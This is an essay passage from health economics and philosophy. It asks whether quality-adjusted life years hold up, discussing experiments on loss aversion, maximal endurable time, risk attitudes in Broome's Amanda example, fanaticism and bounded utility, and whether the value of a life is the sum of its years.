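Doubling is close to what experiments find. In *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018) told 104 students to imagine they would live to 70 and offered them gambles that could lengthen or shorten their lives. The median student gave losses about twice the weight of gains, and this hardly changed across four health states, from full health to moderately severe problems. The median for the Dutch adults was also 2 when the expected length of life was ten years.

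These results mean that people judge the length of their lives against how long they expect to live, and a year short of that age matters more to them than a year beyond it. This differs from each further year simply adding less than the one before. If a woman expects to live to 70, dying at 65 may be about twice as bad for her as living to 75 would be good. Had she expected to live to 60, she would have counted 65 as a gain. A formula that includes only years and health cannot account for these expectations.

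*QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) reports a further experiment, with 99 students, that corrected weights for loss aversion, curvature and the way people treat probabilities. For slight problems with mobility and usual activities, the mean weight was 0.67 by time trade-off and 0.75 by standard gamble. The corrections lowered these weights to 0.49 and 0.51, and the methods no longer differed significantly. Correcting for loss aversion alone lowered the time trade-off weight to 0.54, while correcting for curvature alone lowered it only to 0.61.

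These corrections may explain why the same person gives the same health state different weights under different methods. The agreement between methods is fragile, though, because a significant gap remained when the researchers fitted standard curves to the data instead of using each student's measured responses. It is also hard to accept that slight problems halve the value of a year, when the published Dutch weight for this health state is 0.876. Lipman and colleagues note that their respondents were young, healthy students, and ask for more research before anyone relies on the lower figures.

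### Refusing to trade

Some people will not give up any time. In the Dutch interviews, 15% of the valuations produced a weight of 1, as though the health problems did no harm. One participant ended the interview early because of a religious objection to trading away years of life. Earlier studies that Bleichrodt and Johannesson cite found that people often refuse to trade when they have only a short time left.

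Someone who refuses to trade away years of life may still think the health state is bad. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* is based on interviews with Australian adults. All of them traded at least once, but reasons such as wanting time with the people they loved, hoping for a medical breakthrough and believing that life has value in itself affected how much they would give up. If a father chooses ten years in pain over nine healthy ones because he wants to see as much as possible of his children's lives, he may still think the pain is terrible, but the interviewer has to record a weight above 0.9.

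### Maximal endurable time

Some people consider a very bad health state better than being dead if it lasts a short time, but worse if it lasts a long time. Lipman, Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "maximum endurable time", a term from earlier work by Sutherland and colleagues. Almost half of the participants in the Australian interviews made choices of this kind or described reasons for them. One spoke of being able to "soldier on" for a while. The point after which they wanted no more time ranged from three months to two years.

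A preference that reverses as the years increase is a more serious problem for the formula than a concave curve. Suppose a woman would welcome a year in a very bad state but would rather die at once than have ten years of it. An interviewer who asks about ten years will give the state a negative weight, say −0.2. A treatment that lets her live for six months in that state then counts as a loss of 0.1 QALYs, although she wants it. If the interviewer asks about six months instead, the weight will be positive, and ten years in the state will count as a large benefit. No single weight gives the right answer in both cases. Raising the number of years to a power does not help, because more years at a positive weight would still count as better.

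The experiments that produced smooth curves could not have detected a preference for fewer years in a very bad health state. Bleichrodt and Pinto assumed that people always prefer more time in any health state, and their students imagined migraine and back pain. Lipman and colleagues deliberately used mild and moderate states in their 2018 study because their method fails if someone would rather lose years than gain them. So their evidence that health and time can be separate factors does not extend to the worst states.

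A defender can say, as with boredom in a long life, that the second year in such a state is worse than the first, but the published weight is the same for both years.

### The ECHOUTCOME dispute

The strongest conclusion drawn from evidence of this kind came from ECHOUTCOME, a European research project led by Ariel Beresniak. One of its aims, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, was to assess whether QALYs are scientifically robust. The project surveyed about 1,300 people in Belgium, France, Italy and the UK. *Validation of the underlying assumptions of the quality-adjusted life-years outcome* (Beresniak et al., 2015) compared the values respondents gave to combinations of health state and time with the values the QALY assumptions implied. The two differed significantly, and the researchers concluded that the QALY is an invalid measure. Beresniak recommended that agencies such as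 NICE abandon it, according to the trade publication Pharmafile.

The team held that a single counterexample is enough to refute a scientific assumption. By that standard, the assumptions had been refuted long before, since only ten of the 172 students in 1997 satisfied both conditions exactly. But a health service can use an inexact formula if it knows how large the errors are and whether another method would make smaller ones. A statistically significant difference in a large survey shows that there is an error, but the error may be too small to change many funding decisions.

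Other researchers have rejected linearity without rejecting the whole approach. Bleichrodt and Pinto recommend still multiplying health by time, but with a curved value for time, and Craig and colleagues propose much the same. Both in effect disagree that multiplication itself is at fault. But maximal endurable time and Attema and Brouwer's results suggest that multiplication does sometimes fail, so ECHOUTCOME's diagnosis is partly right. The recommendation to abandon QALYs still does not follow unless the alternatives do better.

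Errors in a value target can matter even if they rarely change a funding decision, because whoever maximises the target may face choices about very long lives and very bad health states.

### What follows if the assumptions fail

All of these experiments are about what people choose, and people can choose badly. Bleichrodt and Johannesson distinguish between whether the QALY model describes preferences and whether it is rational to follow it. Mistakes in long division give us no reason to doubt arithmetic, and some of the results are easy to dismiss as mistakes too. Nobody thinks that a life becomes more or less valuable when we measure it in days, so if that changes someone's choices, the choices are at fault.

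Other departures from the formula do not look like mistakes. A woman who would rather be healthy while her children are young than later gives some years more weight than others, but she has not made an error. A man who could bear three months on a ventilator but not three years has not made one either.

The choices are also hard to dismiss, because the quality weights come from them. Bleichrodt and Pinto observe that health services use QALYs to decide what they ought to do, but get the weights by recording what people in fact choose. If those people do not value time linearly, the weights misrepresent how bad they think the health states are. A defender who considers the public's answers too confused to count against the formula cannot also defend the weights on the grounds that they express the public's preferences.

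Analysts could correct the answers first, but they would need to decide which influences to remove. Removing loss aversion brings the weight closer to what the person really wants if loss aversion is a bias, but it replaces her preferences with someone else's if she has good reason to mind losing years she was counting on. Lipman and colleagues decline to say whether loss aversion is irrational. The method of correction also matters a great deal for severe states. In the Dutch interviews, the worst health state had a mean weight of −0.68 before correction and either −0.94 or −3.41 afterwards, depending on the length and quality of life that the analysts assumed people had used as their starting point. The analysts had no evidence to settle which assumption was right.

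In the same interviews, Lipman and colleagues showed respondents the weights that their answers implied, explained how health services use them and let them change the figures. Depending on the health state, between 38% and 69% left the weight unchanged. Those who changed it usually lowered it, and most changes were in the direction that the correction predicted, but the corrected weights were lower still on average. So people seem to accept, on reflection, that their first answers were somewhat too high, but they don't accept the full correction.

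Someone who shares Broome's view can avoid much of this by saying that the weights should reflect how good a year is for a person, whatever she would choose. Failed tests of preference then don't refute the formula, but the interviews no longer justify the weights, so valuing a year in pain at 0.8 needs some other justification. People who object to the formula face the same problem. If choices are only rough evidence of what is good for people, an exponent of 0.415 does not show that twenty years are only a third better than ten.

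## Does valuing every life year equally commit us to maximising their expected number?

A woman can believe that eighty healthy years are exactly twice as good as forty and still refuse to trade a guaranteed forty years for an even chance of eighty or immediate death. A value target has to rank gambles as well as outcomes, because nearly every policy has uncertain results. A government that knows only that more QALYs are better can rank outcomes, but it can't yet decide which risks to take.

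### Amanda's gamble

Broome's patient Amanda, whose state of poor health has a weight of 0.5, maximises the expected square root of her QALYs when she faces a gamble. Suppose a doctor offers her a treatment that will either give her ten healthy years or kill her at once. Without it she has ten years in poor health, which come to 5 QALYs and a utility of √5, or about 2.24. Ten healthy years have a utility of √10, or about 3.16, and death has a utility of 0. If *p* is the chance of success, she is indifferent when

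p × √10 = √5

which makes *p* equal to √0.5, or about 0.71.

An interviewer who put this choice to Amanda as a standard gamble would record a weight of 0.71. For anyone with her attitude to risk, the standard gamble gives the square root of the true weight, which is too high for every state whose true weight is between 0 and 1. A true weight of 0.25 comes out as 0.5, and 0.81 as 0.9.

Errors of this kind would lead a health service to spend too much on prolonging poor health and too little on relieving it. With a weight of 0.71, curing Amanda's condition for ten years is counted as gaining 2.9 QALYs instead of 5, while keeping her alive and uncured for ten years is counted as gaining 7.1 instead of 5. Broome remarks that multiplying Amanda's years by 0.71 would not give the quantity of anything. She would swap ten poor years for six healthy ones, so the poor years can't be worth 7.1 healthy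 ones to her.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

We can't tell from Amanda's choices whether further QALYs do her less good or she dislikes risk. Broome discusses an assumption that would rule out a dislike of risk, namely that a rational person choosing between gambles always takes the one with the greatest expected goodness for her. He calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, attributes it to Bernoulli, writing in 1738, and finds a similar view in Harsanyi, the economist behind the theorem about adding up different people's QALYs.

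The hypothesis is attractive because it would let researchers work out amounts of good from preferences, without further ethical assumptions. Suppose Basil is indifferent between ten years in poor health and an even chance of ten healthy years or death. If he is rational and the hypothesis is correct, the two options have the same expected goodness for him. If we assign death a value of 0, the ten healthy years are twice as good for him as the ten poor ones, and we don't have to ask whether he simply enjoys taking risks.

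For Amanda, the hypothesis implies that ten poor years are 0.71 times as good as ten healthy ones. Five healthy years are as good for her as the ten poor ones, so they must also be 0.71 times as good as ten healthy years. The first five healthy years would then do her more than twice as much good as the next five. Broome finds it much more plausible that five healthy years are half as good as ten, and that she wants a 71% chance because she is risk averse about her own good. He admits that her preferences do not prove this conclusion.

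Broome's case rests partly on Amanda not discounting her future, but this supports him less than it seems to. Not discounting means that she doesn't mind whether a good year comes early or late. The square root of her total good years doesn't depend on their order either. So a follower of Bernoulli can agree that Amanda treats all her years alike and still hold that each additional year does her less good than the one before. To reject this, Broome needs his ethical assumption that the goodness of a life is the sum of the good in it at each time.

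The disagreement leaves four possible combinations.

| | Acts on a linear utility function | Acts on a curved utility function |
|---|---|---|
| **Goodness is proportional to QALYs** | Basil, if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true | Amanda, as Broome understands her |
| **Goodness is not proportional to QALYs** | Basil, if he likes taking risks | Amanda, if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true |

Broome suggests that Bernoulli's hypothesis may help explain why medical decision theorists like the standard gamble. If so, they have made a mistake, because the method would still give Amanda the wrong quality weight. Analysts could correctly use 0.71 to compare ten poor years with ten healthy ones, but they could not multiply it by a number of years. Doing so would give twenty poor years a value of 14.2 QALYs, although Amanda finds them exactly as good as ten healthy years.

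One can also doubt that there is a fact for the two sides to disagree about. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) cites Broome's later book *Weighing Lives* for the view that the question of how much better one outcome is than another is at best ambiguous, and that expected value theory can give it a meaning. Calling one outcome twice as good as another, measured from death, would then mean that a 50% chance of the first, with death otherwise, is as good as the second for certain.

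The dispute about Amanda is therefore partly verbal, but it has practical consequences when a hospital must choose between giving ten healthy years to one patient and splitting them between two others. If attitudes to gambles define amounts of good, and all three patients are like Amanda, the hospital should help the two. But none of the patients is being asked to gamble, so it is hard to see why their dislike of gambling should decide the matter.

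### Equal treatment does not require linearity

People sometimes defend linearity, particularly in online discussions, by appealing to equality. They argue that all life years are equally valuable, so twice as many must be worth twice as much, and we should maximise the expected number.

Valuing every life year equally does not commit us to maximising their expected number. Suppose an official's utility is the square root of the total number of life years people have. She does not favour her own years over a stranger's, and her utility stays the same if one person loses a year and another gains one. But the first 100 life years in the total give her a utility of 10, and the next 100 add only 4.1.

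Calling life years "equally valuable" may mean that no year in an outcome counts for more than any other, or that an extra year always adds the same utility, however many there are already. Impartiality is a reason to accept the first claim but not the second.

Like Amanda, the official departs from the plain total only when she faces a gamble. If the choice is between 100 life years for certain and a 30% chance of 400, the gamble has the higher expected total, at 120 years. The official still chooses the certain 100 years, because their utility is 10 and the gamble's expected utility is 6. She takes the square root of the total rather than of each person's years, so she is indifferent between ten years for one patient and five for each of two.

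Linearity requires accepting some extreme gambles. Suppose you could give up one life year for a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of creating 10⁵⁰ + 1 life years. The expected number created is very slightly more than one, so anyone who maximises expected life years must accept, although the year will almost certainly be lost for nothing. Some defenders of linearity distrust numbers like these but are still inclined to accept. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of life years at stake would refuse, because the 10⁵⁰ + 1 years have a utility of about 10²⁵, which gives the gamble an expected utility of about 10⁻²⁵, compared with 1 for the certain year.

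But she too would accept if the same tiny chance offered more than 10¹⁰⁰ years. The square root only increases the number of years needed for her to take such a bet.

### The Linear Utility Hypothesis

Linearity is equally troubling when the probabilities are ordinary. The "Linear Utility Hypothesis", as some online writers on decision theory call it, is the assumption that the utility of a person's experiences does not depend on what else exists. It implies that a thousand copies of an inhabited planet have a thousand times the utility of one.

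Now suppose that humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of producing 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble's expected number of good lives is 10¹⁰¹, ten times the number under the safe option. The hypothesis therefore implies that the gamble is better, but nearly everyone would think it mad to accept.

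A defender of linearity may reply that extinction is worse than an absence of lives, because it also destroys humanity's whole potential. To make the safe option better, this extra penalty for extinction would have to exceed the badness of losing 10¹⁰¹ good lives. But if both populations were a thousand times larger, the penalty would have to be a thousand times larger, so no fixed penalty is enough for every version of the gamble. A penalty that grows with the size of humanity's potential future would be enough, but then the utility of the good outcomes is no longer linear.

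Defenders can also question the intuition. We can't picture 10¹⁰⁰ people, and we may react to the exponents, 100 and 102, as though the larger civilisation were only slightly larger. People make similar mistakes with smaller numbers, and on reflection many want to correct them. They may feel equally moved by 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, but accept that preventing 10,000 is ten times as important.

That correction has a justification that doesn't extend to the cosmic gamble. If the world already contains a great many life years, a smooth utility function is almost straight over the small range we can affect. Suppose the existing total is 10¹² life years and we maximise the expected square root of the total. Adding 10,000 years then counts ten times as much as adding 1,000, to within a few parts in a billion. So a health service could safely maximise expected QALYs even if it ought to be cautious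 about the world's total. A patient deciding about the whole of her remaining life cannot use this argument, and neither can anyone deciding whether humanity survives.

As with Amanda, someone might refuse the gamble and still think that the larger civilisation would be a hundred times as good. The example counts against maximising the expected number of good lives, but it doesn't settle whether the number of such lives measures how good the future would be.

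### What a ceiling costs

A person who maximises expected utility can refuse every long-shot bet of this kind only if their utility function is bounded, meaning it has a ceiling that no number of life years can exceed. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the stakes with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 each time. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

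Each swap looks attractive because it offers ten times as much life for a tiny extra risk. Anyone who maximises expected life years would make them all. Amanda would too, despite her ordinary caution about risk, because each swap multiplies her expected utility by √10 × 0.999, or about 3.2.

Suppose instead that a man's utility for a number of years is

years ÷ (years + 100)

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. He makes the first five swaps and then holds a ticket for 100,000 years with a 99.5% chance of working. Its expected utility is 0.99402. The sixth ticket, for a million years, has an expected utility of 0.99392, so he stops. Even if the devil raised the sixth prize to any finite number of years he liked, the man would still refuse, because he is already so close to his ceiling that nothing can make up for the extra risk.

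Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it permits someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight drop in probability. They call it reckless if, for any certain payoff and any probability, however small, it ranks some finite prize at that probability above the certain payoff. They prove that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects is timid, is reckless, or allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

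The ceiling can apply to goodness itself, so that beyond some point more years do hardly any good. It can also apply only to the utility function, so that the years remain just as good but we become extremely cautious about risking them. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional happy years have a limited value, and they think the caution a ceiling requires is also too extreme to be plausible, as the following coin toss illustrates.

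| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | One hour and one second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years bring a person close enough to the ceiling, she must choose option A to avoid one extra second of misery, even though the coin is fair and option B offers 10⁷⁰ times as much happy life.

Other objections concern our ability to help people. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is then changed to save 10,000 instead, except that one win in a hundred goes wrong and saves only 999. This is surely better. Now keep multiplying the main prize by ten and removing one life from the case that goes wrong. After 1,000 changes in all, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If a timid person thinks the original lottery was at least as good as this one, she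 must deny that every change was an improvement, although each saves ten times as many people in 99% of wins and only one fewer in the rest.

A ceiling on the world's total value also makes the importance of what we do depend on places and times we cannot affect. If many wonderful lives in remote galaxies had already brought the total close to its ceiling, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, presses a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt. Some people who suspect that their own preferences are bounded still dislike the idea of an AI with a bounded utility function, because it would care less about them if a billion other people were already doing well.

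*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the objection about distant places and a related argument of Wilkinson's. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that the premises of the Egyptian version survive later criticism from Russell and Goodsell. The objection is serious for a value target because the target is a total over everybody, whereas someone who caps only the utility of her own years need not care how many years the Egyptians had.

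A ceiling on value does not rule out strange bets either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that life has always been excellent, though they cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The first of two policies would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. The second would benefit a few people to the same degree, but only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, total value is already so near the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The utopians may therefore have to choose the second policy, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

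QALY totals can also fall without limit, because some health states have weights below zero. To avoid long-shot bets about suffering, we would need a floor on value as well as a ceiling, so that beyond some point further years of agony would hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even harder to accept than a ceiling, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

### What it costs to have no ceiling

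Someone who maximises expected life years without a ceiling may prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results. Suppose a ticket gives a 1/2 chance of two happy years, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on for ever. Each possible prize adds one year to the expected number, so the expected number is infinite, and she would prefer the ticket to any finite number of years for certain. But every prize is finite, so she would know before playing that she would want to exchange whatever she won for a new ticket, even if she won more than a million years.

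This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which usually involves money. Changing the formula to a square root does not help, because the problem returns with prizes of 4, 16, 64 years and so on at the same probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory faces a similar gamble, whether or not it uses expected utility. A theory can avoid this only by giving up a principle they find even more compelling, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Savage's seven postulates for choice under uncertainty imply that utility is bounded, which rules out such gambles. So someone who accepts those postulates cannot maximise an unlimited expected total.

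Infinite prizes make the problem worse. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some enormous finite number of years to a long life for certain, and would presumably like the same chance of living for ever at least as much. So she must prefer any chance of an infinite life, however small, to any finite life. Beckstead and Thomas note that this may change her reasons more than her behaviour. She would still avoid smoking, but mainly to improve her chance of surviving until someone discovers how to make her life infinitely good, with escaping lung cancer only a minor benefit.

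Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, and argues that the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and be certain of preventing one death. She can instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. This research has a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value theory favours the research if value increases without limit with the number of good lives, and Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive. But he cites evidence that people judge small probabilities badly. For example, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

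That evidence weakens our confidence in intuitions about very long odds. It does much less to explain away the refusal to risk humanity's survival on a 10% chance, because nobody has trouble with the probabilities in that case. Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern what a ceiling would require. They show that refusing every long shot has drawbacks, but they do not make the positronium bet itself more attractive.

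Someone who can't decide between these views may want to give some weight to each. Beckstead and Thomas show that this compromise can fail if she treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. Suppose she is 99% confident in a bounded utility function and 1% confident in a linear one. If she maximises expected utility and always prefers an option that both theories favour, her utility function must be a weighted sum of the two. The linear part grows without limit as the number of life years increases, however small its weight, so she ends up reckless. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds more plausible, but then she ignores the other.

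It may be a mistake to demand a verdict in every case. According to an online *Summary*, Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* defends a middle position, permissivism, on which a person's preferences can be incomplete. She need not prefer either the long shot or the certain benefit, nor regard them as equally good. This may be a sensible attitude, but nobody can hold it while maximising an expected QALY total, because given any two finite totals, either they are equal or one is larger.

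## Is the value of a life the sum of the values of its years?

Broome had to assume that the good in Amanda's life adds up over time in order to treat her caution as a dislike of risk. His other ethical assumption was that the good at any time depends only on the quality of life at that time. If either assumption is false, a QALY total can misstate how good a life is, even when nothing is uncertain and every quality weight is correct. Broome has doubts about both assumptions and does not insist on them.

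### Adding up and treating all times alike

Broome regards it as beyond doubt that, as part of the first assumption holds, the good a person has at different times somehow affects how good her life is overall. He also defends the more controversial claim that all times count alike, so that swapping the good of one year with the good of another would not change the life's value. He argues that we are judging the life as a whole, and that a good year at thirty and a good year at seventy are equally hers. Someone who discounts her future therefore sometimes prefers the option that is worse for her.

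He is less confident that the amounts add up, because a sum doesn't reflect how evenly the good is spread. Twenty years at 0.6 come to 12 QALYs, and so do ten years at 0.4 plus ten at 0.8. Someone who thinks the steady life is better could instead add up the square root of each year's weight, which gives 15.5 for the steady life and 15.3 for the uneven one. The result is no longer a number of QALYs, but the rule still treats all times alike, since the uneven life scores 15.3 whichever decade comes first.

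Broome's doubts about the other assumption concern age and length of life. By quality of life he means a state of health, and he supposes that everything else that matters to the person stays the same. But her age can't stay the same, and good health may let her enjoy life more at twenty than at eighty. Analysts also can't hold length of life constant when they compare treatments that change it. Broome suggests that being active may matter more in a short life, and freedom from pain in a long one. If so, being active but in pain is worth more to a woman with one year to live than to a woman with forty, and the state has no fixed weight.

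### Rising and falling lives

Suppose one woman spends ten years at a quality weight of 0.4 and then ten at 0.8, while another has the same two decades in reverse order. Each has 12 QALYs, yet many people would say the woman whose life improves has the better life.

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), J. David Velleman builds a general argument on this judgement. He describes one life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. He stipulates that every moment in one life matches a moment of equal well-being in the other. He thinks most people would still prefer the life that improves. His argument requires only that this preference be reasonable, because anyone who thinks a life's well-being is the sum of the well-being of its moments must reject it from the start.

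This objection goes further than the worry about evenness. Any rule that treats all times alike in Broome's sense, including the sum of square roots, must rank the two lives equally, so Velleman's example challenges the claim that Broome was ready to defend.

But Velleman does not think that later years count for more. Michael Slote holds that we give more weight to what happens late in life, and he compares a politician who gains office after years out of power with one who gains it young and then loses it for good. Velleman imagines offering a politician ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, and telling him nothing else about his life. He expects the politician to be more or less indifferent unless he learns that the later success would come at the end of a slow rise, or that the earlier one would come just before a collapse.

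Broome's defence therefore doesn't quite establish his conclusion. Velleman can agree that every year is equally the politician's own and that no year matters more because of its date. He can still hold that the relations between years matter, and swapping two years changes those relations.

Some of Velleman's other cases keep the order of good and bad years fixed. In one life, a man's first ten years of marriage are unhappy, but the marriage matures and he is content from then on. In another, the same ten years end in divorce, and he is then equally content with someone else. If the bad years have a weight of 0.4 and the good ones 0.8, the two lives have the same QALYs in the same order. Velleman thinks the first life may still be better, because the early struggle leads to the later happiness instead of going to waste. Similarly, he argues that if lives were sums, someone who had suffered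 a tragedy would have no more reason to learn from it than to learn something equally valuable from a book.

From such cases he concludes that no formula can calculate the value of a life from amounts of momentary well-being, even if it takes account of their order. He applies this to medicine, where a patient may reasonably be willing to die although she could have a few more good weeks, or unwilling to die although she can expect only hardship, because she cares about how her life ends. In a QALY total, dying earlier would count as a loss in the first case and, if the hardship is weighted below zero, as a gain in the second.

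Another of his arguments is less convincing. He says that if well-being adds up, a bad childhood permanently lowers the value a life can reach, yet nobody concludes from the first chapters of a biography that the subject is already years behind. But the lower maximum still allows a very good life. A child who spends fifteen years at 0.2 loses 12 QALYs, and if she then lives in full health until eighty, she will have 68. It also seems true that her life would have been better without the miserable childhood.

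### How people rate whole lives

Psychologists have tested whether people judge a life by something like the sum of the values of its years. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which participants rated how desirable various lives were. One life belonged to Jen, who had no husband or children, was extremely happy, and died instantly and painlessly in a car crash. According to LitCharts' study guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, some participants read that she died at 30 and others that she died at 60. In another version she lived five years longer, and those years were pleasant but less happy than before.

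Participants paid little attention to how long a life lasted, and they rated a wonderful life lower when it included the extra years. The researchers call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it continued for some years that were bad but less terrible. Both results conflict with adding up the values of the years. If Jen's first sixty years have a weight of 1 and the next five a weight of 0.6, the extra years raise her total from 60 to 63 QALYs. If someone else has thirty years at −0.5 followed by five at −0.2, the extra years lower the total from −15 to −16.

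The way a life ended seems to have affected participants' judgments in itself. If they had been judging only the average quality of each life instead of its total, a few milder years would have had the same effect wherever they fell, but the effect was weaker when the researchers put those years in the middle of the life.

But these ratings are a poor guide to how good the lives are. If they were correct, living happily to 60 would be hardly better than living happily to 30, and few parents would believe that of their child. People make similar judgements about short episodes, and those judgements look like plain mistakes. *Affective integration in climate change communication* describes an experiment in which participants preferred a longer period in painfully cold water to a shorter one if it ended less painfully. Jen's case is more like this experiment than like Slote's politicians, since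 her last five years don't undo anything she achieved earlier.

The distinction matters if researchers start to base quality weights on what people remember. *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* discusses converting ratings of an experience's most intense point and its end into QALYs, and notes that this would disregard the rest of the experience. With such weights, the total would include errors of memory.

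*What makes a life meaningful?*, a survey study, provides better support for Velleman. Participants' judgements of how meaningful a life was depended on how its parts were ordered and whether they formed a coherent whole. But a meaningful life can still be very bad for the person who lives it.

### Goods that the weights left out

A defender of the sum can reply that the comparison between rising and falling lives leaves out how people feel about the course of their lives. A politician who succeeds after long effort feels vindicated, while one who succeeds early and then fails may spend decades regretting it. Those feelings make particular years better or worse, so a proper quality weight should include them. Suppose vindication raises the good decade of the rising life from 0.8 to 0.85, and regret lowers the bad decade of the falling life from 0.4 to 0.35. The rising life then has 12.5 QALYs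 and the falling life 11.5, which matches the judgment that the rising life is better.

This reply is fair if the quality weight covers more than the EQ-5D, which does not record regret. But Velleman stipulated that the two lives contain equal totals of momentary well-being, with everything included. He expects some defenders of summing to say that we can't accept this stipulation, and that we unknowingly imagine the joys and miseries of adulthood as more intense than those of childhood. He answers that people who prefer the rising life would give a different reason, which is that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. Their stated reason is weak evidence, because people don't mention assumptions they haven't noticed making.

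The marriage is a better test because we can hold the man's feelings fixed. Suppose he is just as content each day with his second wife as he would have been with his first, and seldom thinks about the divorce. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. On his view the man has lost nothing, and we should judge a life by adding up the good in it and subtracting the bad.

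Anyone who disagrees with Kraut must decide whether the extra good of a saved marriage belongs to any particular time. It can hardly belong to the unhappy years, since, as Velleman points out, we don't say that a deprived childhood was not so bad after all because the child's hopes later came true. But it might belong to the happy ones. Campbell argues in *When the Shape of a Life Matters* that one kind of shape can be good or bad for us at particular moments, so we could include it in the weights for those moments. The value of a life could then still be the sum of the values of its years, but Broome's other assumption would be false. Two men with the same health and the same moods would have different weights for the same year because of what happened a decade earlier, and an interviewer would need to know their histories to determine those weights.

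Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, separates the question of whether a life's shape matters from the question of why it matters. How much of the sum can be kept also depends on the second question. If decline is bad in itself, an analyst could subtract a penalty whenever a person's quality weight falls. But if only the story matters, as Velleman thinks, this correction would fail in the marriage case.

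Velleman's examples compare lives with equal amounts of well-being, so someone could accept them and still think that a life's shape only breaks ties between lives with similar totals. But he also suggests something much stronger, that some unhappy turns in a life are so bad that no amount of momentary well-being elsewhere could make up for them. People make similar claims about lives that have no particular shape.

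### Ten thousand drab years

If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, a life at any quality weight above zero can outweigh a life in full health if it lasts long enough. Eighty years in full health come to 80 QALYs, while ten thousand years at a weight of 0.01 come to 100. At a weight of 0.001, a life would have to last more than 80,000 years to exceed 80 QALYs.

J. M. E. McTaggart accepted this conclusion in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He imagined a creature like an oyster, with hardly any consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, and held that its life, if long enough, would be better than any human life. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant but saw no good reason to reject it.

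In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp asks you to imagine that you are a soul waiting for a life. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and honour, and die at 77. You can instead choose the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath, and the angel will make that life as long as you like. Most people would choose Haydn's life no matter how long the oyster's lasted.

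Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compares a "Century of Ecstasy" with a "Drab Eternity", in which nothing bad ever happens but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He believes that every day of the drab life would be worth living, and that the century would still give him the better life. (His Repugnant Conclusion raises the same puzzle about numbers of people instead of years.)

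Someone who gives the drab life a weight of 0.01 would exchange ten years of it for about five weeks in full health, which is not an odd choice. Under the formula, the same rate makes 10,000 years of the drab life equal to a century in full health. One can accept the rate for ten years and refuse it for 10,000, but only by rejecting constant proportional trade-off.

Some defenders of the sum say that we reject the drab life only because we can't imagine such large numbers. Parfit (2016) considers this reply, as applied to numbers of people, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* He grants that intuition sometimes fails in this way, as when people underestimate what natural selection can achieve in millions of years. But he argues that we can understand the belief that no number would be enough without picturing a number. The same is true of years, and ten thousand years isn't too long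 to imagine, since it is only about twice as long as people have had writing. Multiplication may correct our feelings about large numbers of deaths, but it doesn't make the oyster's life much more appealing.

Another reply is that 10,000 years of muzak would be unbearably boring. Boredom would lower the weight, perhaps below zero, and the total would no longer reach 100. This is probably true of human beings, so few human lives would have a constant weight of 0.01 for so long. But the reply does not help with a life that did. Parfit thinks that some people could make even drab conditions fairly good, by composing long poems in their heads, and that others would find the same conditions worse than nothing. He therefore changes the example to beings with much simpler minds than ours, which, like Crisp's oyster, would not get bored.

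### Would a good life stay good for ever?

Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that boredom would eventually ruin even a good human life. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. Everything meaningful that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has become cold and indifferent. When the time comes to take the elixir again, she refuses and dies.

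Williams thinks no one could escape Elina's fate. If her character stays the same, she must eventually run out of experiences that matter to her. If her character changes so much that she always has new interests, it is unclear why she should look forward to that future now. Her reasons for staying alive come from her present aims, which her future self would no longer share.

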